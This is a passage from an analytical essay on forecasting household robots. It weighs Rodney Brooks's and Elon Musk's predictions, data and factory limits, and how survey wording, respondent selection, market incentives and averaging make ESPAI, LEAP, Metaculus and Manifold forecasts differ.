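| The same robot as an affordable product | 2035 | Date in danger |
| Helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Correct, because no robot reliably does even one |
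| Carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door, in regular use | 2028 | Correct, because there are no plausible demonstrations |
| Has dexterous hands that are generally available | 2030 | Still open |

In most of these predictions, Brooks claimed only that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such predictions are easy to get right, since someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" for every robot would have a perfect score for decades. They show that Brooks was right to doubt people who promised these robots sooner, but not whether he expected the robots at about the right time. When he did set a deadline, he could be too optimistic, as when he predicted that tourists would be taking suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026.

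Brooks also judges his own predictions, and he isn't always consistent. In 2018, he said no driverless taxi service would take passengers between arbitrary points in a major US city before 2032. Waymo's service in San Francisco looks much like such a service. Brooks treats the question as open and stresses that Waymo's cars still get help from remote staff. But he counts Waymo-style services when judging his prediction about driverless taxis in 50 cities. By that standard, the 2032 prediction was probably several years too pessimistic.

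His date of 2026 for a robot that can get around ordinary homes looks better. In mid-2026, he dismissed the homes in humanoid videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. He has some authority on this, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Soon afterwards, Figure announced its test in 30 rented homes. This partly addresses his objection, although the test didn't include stairs and the homes were probably tidier than most. If someone soon repeats the test in lived-in homes, his date will have been about right.

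### Elon Musk's promises

In 2018, Brooks gave 2032 and 2036 as the earliest dates for two stages of settling Mars. At the time, they seemed wildly pessimistic beside Elon Musk's predictions, but Brooks now considers them wildly optimistic. He also says Tesla's supposedly driverless taxis still have a human driver on board or following in another car.

This history is a reason to discount Musk's latest forecast for Optimus, which is large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027. Tesla could meet that date with robots that can't do housework, so the date isn't a forecast of a capable household robot.

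Musk's companies have also surprised the sceptics. Brooks admits he didn't foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase Falcon 9 launches, which grew by 38% a year for eight years. The rocket already worked in 2018, whereas a settlement on Mars needed technology that didn't exist. A general household robot is more like the Mars settlement for now. Once one works reliably, though, Musk's missed dates may be a poor guide to how fast its makers can expand.

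### What happened with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars worked in demonstrations decades before many people could use them. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By 2025, Waymo offered its service in five major US cities, and in 2026 it had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

Much of the delay came from rare situations. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark signals. The staff couldn't keep up with the requests, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Household robots that rely on remote operators could have the same problem if a software fault or a new appliance causes thousands of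 them to need help at once.

However, companies can sell robots for laundry and tidying at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable on a road, because dropping a towel does little harm and a driving mistake can kill someone. The car precedent applies more to robots that use a stove, climb stairs or lift people.

### Why robots might stay behind software

Training data is an obvious difference between robots and language models. Language models learned from a vast amount of text that people had already written. Nobody had recorded billions of hours of people handling pans and towels, which is why Figure is paying people to film their chores. Brooks thinks more recordings won't be enough, because humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching robots the wrong things. He points out that most robots in videos just pinch an object between two fingers. People can grasp things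 they can't see and handle several small objects in one hand.

In March 2025, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would still be "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. That would rule out a household robot for at least a decade if it needed hands like ours, but it may not. Denain and Rivière note that better software has often made up for limited hardware, as when Physical Intelligence's robots did precise work with simple grippers. Some of Brooks's other objections are already out of date. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoids' batteries last minutes rather than hours, but 1X's NEO runs for four hours.

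Safety is a harder problem for walking robots. An industrial robot has a red button that cuts the power to its motors. If someone presses such a button on a humanoid balancing on two legs, the robot may fall on them. Brooks estimates that the danger from a walking robot grows roughly with the cube of its weight, so a robot half as heavy would be about an eighth as dangerous. Lighter robots can't support an elderly person, but they can fold shirts. A robot on wheels avoids most of the safety problem if the home has no stairs.

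Factory capacity will limit how quickly robots spread. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if none went into other products.

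These figures are a useful check on sales forecasts. In one of Denain and Rivière's scenarios, humanoid production reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and is then doubling every nine months. If it kept doubling at that rate without a further surge in demand, the number of humanoids made from 2028 to 2030 would be

$$\int_0^3 200{,}000 \times 2^{t/0.75}\,dt \approx 3.2 \text{ million}$$

Adding the humanoids made earlier gives about 3.4 million. The Metaculus median for sales before 2031 was 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks alone, so almost every humanoid would have to go to a home. A surge in demand could raise production well above this, but Metaculus forecasters were at least assuming that a great deal would go right. According to Brooks, the chief executive of one humanoid company said that humanoids would be in 10% of US households by 2030. That would be about 13 million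 robots, or 800 times the world's production in 2025.

Factory capacity affects when the first capable robot arrives much less than it affects how many households own one. Forecasts of robot ownership could therefore be far too early even if forecasts of what robots can do are about right.

### Could robots speed up as software did?

The researchers who were too optimistic about laundry in 2016 expected progress from the methods of the time. Robot makers now use foundation models, large models that learn from broad data before companies adapt them to particular tasks. In Figure's home test, the robot succeeded about six times as often with general pretraining as without it. If more data keeps producing gains like this, robots could improve as suddenly as language models did, and the earlier errors would be a poor guide to the accuracy of current forecasts.

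But that comparison is between two versions of one system, so it doesn't measure year-to-year progress. Software forecasters went wrong after years of steady gains from larger models and more data. Robot makers have only begun to show a similar trend, and their data is much more expensive.

AI systems could also speed up the research. In both 2022 and 2023, the median ESPAI respondent gave about an even chance that, once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. AI systems could write better control software and design cheaper hands. They would still have to wait for robots to fold real laundry and for joints to wear out, although a company with thousands of robots could run many tests at once. Capable robots might eventually help build factories and other robots. Denain and Rivière mostly leave this effect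 out of their estimates because it would matter only after companies had deployed many robots.

The direction of the error greatly changes when to expect the household robot. In November 2025, the Metaculus median was April 2032, about 6.4 years away. The researchers ESPAI surveyed expected a good AI-written essay in 9.6 years, and it took about 6.6. If the household robot is early by the same proportion, it will arrive in spring 2030. Laundry folding has taken at least 1.7 times as long as the researchers expected, and the same ratio would put the household robot in late 2036 or later. Each date relies on a correction from a single task, so neither is a forecast.

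Past robot forecasts slightly favor the correction toward a later date, but that correction is based on forecasts AI researchers made in 2016. Metaculus forecasters in 2025 had already seen robots fall behind language models and may have allowed for it. Pushing their date back four years could count the same delay twice.

We can't yet say whether experts or crowds have the better record on robots, because no decided robot question has forecasts from both an expert panel and a crowd. The experts' forecast for laundry was clearly too early, and their forecast for LEGO probably was too. The crowds have one nearly decided question, but it is about whether a company will sell a robot, not what the robot can do.

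## Why does one source expect robots sooner than another?

Forecasters disagree about household robots partly because they have different beliefs about robots. But a gap between two sources can also come from how the question was worded, who chose to answer it, or how the organisers combined the answers, so two groups with identical beliefs could produce forecasts that are years apart.

### Wording

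The best evidence on wording comes from ESPAI, which randomly assigned each researcher one of two question formats. In 2023, it asked half the researchers in how many years a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, or 10, 20 and 40 when the milestone was machines outperforming humans at every task. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the two halves' answers almost certainly comes from the format.

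Grace and colleagues report that researchers who named dates put a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The difference went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so the organisers weight both equally to produce the published date of 2047.

The gap is just as clear in the raw answers, which Adamczewski examined before any curve fitting. Researchers who named dates gave a median wait of 20 years for a 50% chance, while those asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%. The pattern is the same for the automation of retail sales. The median researcher asked about 2043 gave it a 50% chance, but only about 15% of those who named dates put the 50% point in 2043 or later.

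Grace and colleagues don't explain this effect. Respondents may take a list of years running up to 50 as a sign that a long wait is normal.

For the household robot, Metaculus forecasters give a range of dates, while Manifold traders bet on whether it will arrive before 2030. If the ESPAI effect applied here, Manifold would have the later forecast. Manifold's probability of arrival before 2030 was actually about 20 percentage points higher than Metaculus's, so the effect can't explain the gap and might be hiding a larger disagreement. However, regular forecasters may be less sensitive to question format. And if the years in a question influence respondents, a deadline as close as 2030 could push forecasts earlier.

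The other wording difference in ESPAI has a larger effect. The organisers asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the years in which each forecast reached 50%.

| ESPAI round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
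| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates should be close together. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task in 2047, it is hard to see why they couldn't do surgery until decades later. Both questions were only about what was feasible, so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap.

The questions also differed in other ways. Before forecasting all occupations, researchers forecast four (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made the automation of every occupation seem further away. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

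A third possible reason, and the one that matters most for robots, is that people asked about "AI" tend to picture software, so their dates for general AI leave out most housework. After testing the questions on people, Grace and colleagues suspected that some respondents thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If people do tend to picture software, a question that mentions ironing and glassware would get later dates than one about AI in general, or one like LEAP's disputed scenarios, which mention robots in only a line or two.

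Definitions of general AI also differ in how much physical work they include. ESPAI's covers every task, one in *Forecasting AI Progress* covers more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and LEAP's covers only non-physical tasks. A household robot could arrive before AI meets ESPAI's definition and long after it meets LEAP's.

Changing the format of a survey about household robots could plausibly shift its forecast as much as anything robot makers do in a year. If researchers who named dates gave a median of April 2032, they would be expecting a wait of a little over five years. Doubling that wait, as in ESPAI, would move the median to the second half of 2037. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the doubling in ESPAI comes from a question about all human tasks.

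People who quote a survey can make its forecast seem earlier or later by choosing which question wording to report. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 ESPAI results and found seven that gave a date for all tasks or all occupations. Six of the seven gave only the date for tasks, which was 69 years earlier than the date for occupations.

### Who answers

A common explanation for Metaculus' early dates is that its users believe general AI is coming soon. They do expect it sooner than most other groups. In 2023, the Metaculus median was 2039, according to Grace and colleagues. The forecasting group Samotsvety said 2043, two estimates from AI safety experts were 2040 and 2060, and the researchers in ESPAI said 2047. By 2025, the Metaculus median had moved to 2031. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts still said 2050 and its superforecasters 2047, although their question set a high bar.

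It is less clear that this belief also makes people expect household robots early, though some evidence suggests the two are linked. In the AI Digest survey, volunteers who expected machines to do everything by 2030 also tended to forecast higher scores on software tests. Similarly, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) found that people who expected human-level machines sooner also expected automation to threaten more of the 70 occupations listed within two decades.

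Belief in early general AI is a reasonable explanation for Metaculus users' general AI forecasts, but it is only a guess about their robot forecasts until someone compares the same users' dates for both. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers ESPAI surveyed brought their date for all tasks forward by 13 years but hardly changed their date for laundry. Metaculus forecasters, who supposedly lean towards early dates, were also more conservative about the household robot than Manifold traders.

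Walsh's survey also shows how far volunteers' forecasts can differ from those of invited experts. In early 2017, Walsh asked 200 AI researchers, 101 roboticists and 548 readers of a news website when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The readers found the survey through an invitation at the end of an article about an AI beating top poker players.

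| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Roboticists | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |

The readers' median was more than 20 years earlier than that of either expert group. LEAP's members of the public expect less progress than its experts on most questions, so the difference may come from how the readers were recruited rather than from their lack of expertise. Someone who finishes an article about a poker-playing AI and then volunteers for a survey is probably more impressed by AI than a typical member of the public. Metaculus and Manifold also attract people who are already interested in their questions. But the two surveys were eight years apart and asked different things, so this is only a plausible explanation.

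Experts who choose to answer a survey can also be unrepresentative. Walsh describes an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which 64% of the people invited from a conference on general AI responded, compared with 31% of everyone invited. This group, the most interested in general AI, made up 72 of the 170 respondents and typically gave earlier dates than the rest.

ESPAI's organisers tried to avoid attracting mainly enthusiasts by describing the topic vaguely in their invitations, as the future of AI progress, and paying people to take part. Only 15% of those they contacted responded in 2023, but few respondents seem to have been enthusiasts, as just 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would outperform humans at every task. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were underrepresented, but citations had no significant effect on the dates people gave.

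One characteristic that did matter was where people had studied. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. They made up about 39% of those who answered that question, and people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. If the response rate for people who had studied in Asia was equally low, their true share would be about 46%, and correcting for it would bring the date forward by roughly

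$$(0.46 - 0.39) \times 11 \approx 0.8 \text{ years}$$

That is small beside the 17-year effect of the question format.

Which AI researchers are surveyed seems to matter even less for physical tasks. In 2023, the organisers expanded the survey from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues compared researchers who had published at the original two with those who hadn't. The two groups' forecast dates differed by about three weeks for folding laundry and by under three months for assembling LEGO.

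LEAP's organisers had more control over their panel because they picked prominent people one by one. This keeps out people who merely like answering surveys about AI. But it also makes the panel's forecast depend on whom the organisers consider prominent, and a roboticist who works in a laboratory may be less visible than a commentator. It is hard to say whether this would make a robot forecast earlier or later.

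### Do roboticists expect robots later?

Roboticists and AI researchers gave similar dates in Walsh's survey. The roboticists' median date was four years later, but their date for a 10% chance was two years earlier, and both gaps are small for forecasts spanning several decades. The survey therefore gives only slight support to the idea that roboticists would give later dates than other AI experts because they know how often robots drop things.

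On average, roboticists thought automation threatened 29.0 of the 70 occupations, and AI researchers said 31.1. The difference was not statistically significant. The spread of the answers gives a 95% range for the true difference of about zero to four or five occupations. So roboticists may be a little more cautious, but Walsh's data rule out a large difference between the two fields in 2017.

The question was also a poor test of what roboticists know, because it covered most human professions. Someone who spends their career on robot hands has no special insight into when a computer could replace a lawyer. If Walsh had asked about a household task such as folding fitted sheets, the two groups might have differed much more.

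LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts disagreed much more. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%.

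If the same is true of robots, replacing economists with engineers would change a large panel's median by less than people expect. In a panel of five or ten, though, the choice of individuals could change it a lot. A panel with several people like Rodney Brooks would give a very different date from one with several people like David Reger, although both men have spent years around robots.

### Incentives

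Unlike forecasters on platforms and traders in markets, researchers who answered ESPAI had nothing to gain from being right. In 2023, the organisers offered them $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, regardless of how much thought they put into their answers, and promised to keep the results anonymous. In a pilot with paid and unpaid groups, the money substantially raised the response rate.

Rewards for accuracy should make people more careful without making them more aggressive or more conservative, but they don't always work. Hypermind's forecasters were competing for prize money when they badly underestimated AI's score on the MATH benchmark.

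The way platforms score forecasts may also make crowds slightly more conservative about robots. A forecaster earns points for predicting how the site will resolve the question, so every condition in the rules is a possible reason for a "no". *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of Metaculus' yes-or-no questions resolve to "yes" and that the site annuls about 8%. Regular users learn that most proposed events don't happen in time. An ESPAI respondent has no such experience and is told to ignore whether any laboratory would attempt the task.

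The 30% figure covers every subject, including many events that were never likely, so it isn't a forecast for robots. But it may help explain why experienced forecasters might hesitate over the household robot even after seeing an impressive video. The effect is probably a few percentage points, though nobody has measured it for robots.

Company leaders have the most obvious reason to give early dates, which can attract investors, customers and staff. According to Murphy and colleagues, leaders of the top AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, far earlier than most of the panel does. Commercial interest could explain the difference. Leaders may also know about systems that outsiders haven't seen, or people who expect fast progress may be more likely to start AI companies.

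LEAP's industry experts also work in a business that benefits from excitement about AI, yet their forecasts hardly differed from those of academics. So a job in industry doesn't seem to distort people's answers to a survey. The same may not be true of chief executives speaking in public, such as Reger, who sells robots and claimed that they will take over every physical task within two to five years. One such opinion barely changes the median of a panel of hundreds, but it can easily become a news headline.

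### Money tied up until 2030

A trader who thinks a price is wrong may still leave it alone, because correcting it means locking up money until the market closes. Suppose a real-money market offered contracts on a household robot arriving before 2030. Someone who buys "no" for $n$ dollars gets one dollar if there is no robot. If the true chance of a robot is $q$ and the market has $T$ years to run, the expected return per year is

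$$\left(\frac{1-q}{n}\right)^{1/T} - 1$$

At the start of December 2026, such a market would have about 3.1 years left. If "no" cost 50 cents and the true chance of a robot were 40%, the return would be

$$\left(\frac{0.60}{0.50}\right)^{1/3.1} - 1 \approx 6\%$$

That is a modest reward for spotting a 10-point error, especially with a 40% chance of losing the whole stake. Now suppose the market is about something very unlikely, with a true chance of 1%, and "no" costs 95 cents. The return is only

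$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^{1/3.1} - 1 \approx 1.3\%$$

If a savings account pays 4%, a sensible trader will put money there instead of betting against something unlikely. The market can then keep showing a 5% chance of it even if everyone thinks the chance is 1%.

The same arithmetic shows how large an error can persist. At 4% a year, a dollar in savings grows to about $1.13 by 2030. If everyone agrees that the robot has a 40% chance, buying "no" beats saving only if it costs less than 53 cents (0.60 ÷ 1.13), which means "yes" must be priced above 47%. "Yes" is a better buy than savings only below 35 cents (0.40 ÷ 1.13). The price could therefore sit anywhere between 35% and 47% without giving anyone a reason to trade. For the event with a true chance of 1%, it could be as high as 12%.

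So tied-up money lets long shots stay overpriced and near-certainties underpriced, which fits the bias towards 50% that Page and Clemen found in distant markets. For an event with a chance near 50%, the error could go either way. The error in this example is at most about seven points, so it could explain only part of the gap between Metaculus and Manifold.

If a platform pays 4% interest on the money in open positions, a trader gives up little by waiting, and most of this effect disappears. Interest rates vary between platforms and can change, so anyone adjusting a price for this bias should check them first.

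Manifold traders can use their play money in other markets, even though they can't put it in a savings account. A trader who buys "no" at 50% when the true chance of a robot is 40% expects to make 20% by 2030. A market that offers the same return by next month is far more attractive. Good traders may therefore neglect the household robot market for years, leaving it to people who care about robots or enjoy arguing about them. If those people are mostly enthusiasts, the price will be too high, but there is no data on who they are.

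### Old surveys and new demonstrations

A survey records what people thought when they answered, but readers may not see the results until much later. In an extreme case, researchers answered ESPAI's 2023 survey in October 2023, and a peer-reviewed journal published the paper in October 2025. A reader who cited it as new that month would have been citing opinions that were two years old.

Forecasts can change a lot in two years. In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, ESPAI's date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. Metaculus' date for general AI became eight years earlier between 2023 and 2025. An old survey's dates are too late if the field has since advanced faster than people expected, and too early if progress has disappointed, as it did for laundry folding after 2016.

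Repeating a survey helps, though people may not change their answers much. After nine months of rapid progress in AI, LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact on society. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved more than a point higher and 11% more than a point lower.

Crowds can react within hours, so they risk reacting too strongly to a good video. The comments on Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* show why the price doesn't necessarily jump. One trader posted a video of Figure's latest robot and wrote that it could now do almost everything on the list. Another replied that the company could have set up the tasks, trained the robot for them and filmed several takes. The price was 52% in July 2025 and 53% in late November, after four months of new demonstrations.

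For household robots, the most important new evidence is probably Figure's 30-home test in September 2026. LEAP's experts answered their robotics questions before April, so their forecasts can't reflect it. But the Metaculus and Manifold figures are older still, from November and December 2025, so comparing them with a newer survey gives the panel an advantage. The forecast for a cheap robot that learns from video rose from 45% to 74%, which suggests that robot forecasts can change by tens of percentage points in nine months, although some of that rise may have come from new forecasters.

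On the day XPT closed in 2022, Metaculus forecasters already expected advanced AI earlier than either of XPT's groups did, so outdated forecasts can't explain every difference between panels and crowds.

### Medians and averages

Suppose five experts expect a household robot in 2029, 2030, 2032, 2036 and 2063. The median is 2032. The mean is

$$\frac{2029 + 2030 + 2032 + 2036 + 2063}{5} = 2038$$

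The organisers could report either the mean or the median from the same answers. If the most sceptical expert switched from 2063 to 2113, the mean would move to 2048, but the median would stay at 2032. If that expert answered "never", the mean could not be calculated.

ESPAI has this problem. Some researchers wrote "never" when asked about full automation, and the organisers entered that as 100 million years. Among researchers who named dates for all occupations, the median wait for a 50% chance was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years.

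ESPAI's organisers average probabilities instead of dates, which avoids the absurd mean date but can make the forecast earlier. When researchers gave the chance that machines would be able to do all occupations within 20 years, the median answer was 2% and the mean was 12%. Most thought it was nearly impossible, but a few confident optimists raised the mean. Adamczewski found that using the mean instead of the median makes early dates look more likely and late dates less certain. When Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and used medians, the date for a 50% chance was 2073, compared with the widely quoted 2047.

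The way each source combines its forecasts is unlikely to explain much of any difference between LEAP and Metaculus, because LEAP reports medians for most questions and Metaculus uses a weighted median. It could matter more for the gap between Metaculus and Manifold, because a market price behaves more like an average. If traders bet to maximise the long-run growth of their money, the price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by how much money each has.

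If five people gave the robot chances of 5%, 15%, 30%, 85% and 90% of arriving before 2030, Metaculus would show roughly the median, 30%. If the same five traded with equal amounts of money, the price would be about 45%. This 15-point gap resembles the actual gap between the two sites, even though both figures come from the same beliefs.

The example assumes that forecasters are divided and that a minority are confident optimists. If that minority were instead certain that no robot would arrive, the average would fall below the median. Individual forecasts from both sites would show which case applies, but the published medians and prices can't show how divided the forecasters are.

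### How the causes compare

Only the effects of wording have been tested in randomized experiments, and those experiments weren't about household robots. Tied-up money and averaging can distort forecasts as a matter of arithmetic, but this shows only that they could distort a robot forecast. The evidence for the other causes comes from comparisons between groups that differ in several ways at once. The sizes in the table are rough estimates for a household robot.

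| Cause | Direction | Likely size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a probability for a set year instead of naming a date | Later | Could double the wait in a survey; unclear for crowds | Strong for AI researchers, from random assignment |
| Asking about occupations instead of tasks | Later | Decades for all human work; unknown for chores | Strong that the gap exists, weak on why |
| Metaculus users' belief in early general AI | Earlier | Unknown | Plausible; the belief is well documented, but its effect on robot forecasts isn't |
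| Which AI researchers accept a survey | Slightly later in ESPAI | Under a year | Moderate, from comparisons of respondents |
| Asking roboticists instead of other AI experts | Possibly later | Probably small in a large panel | Weak; one survey from 2017 found no significant difference |
| Strict rules on platforms | Later | A few percentage points | Plausible |
| Company interest | Earlier | Years in public statements, almost nothing in a large panel's median | Plausible |
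| Money tied up in a market | Towards 50% | Up to about seven points either way for a chance of 40–50% | Strong for distant markets in general, untested for robots |
| Old survey answers | Later if progress has been fast, earlier if it has been slow | Possibly tens of percentage points in a year | Strong for general AI, moderate for robots |
| Averaging instead of taking a median | Later for dates, usually higher for small probabilities | Up to about 15 points in a divided crowd | Certain as arithmetic, plausible for Metaculus and Manifold |
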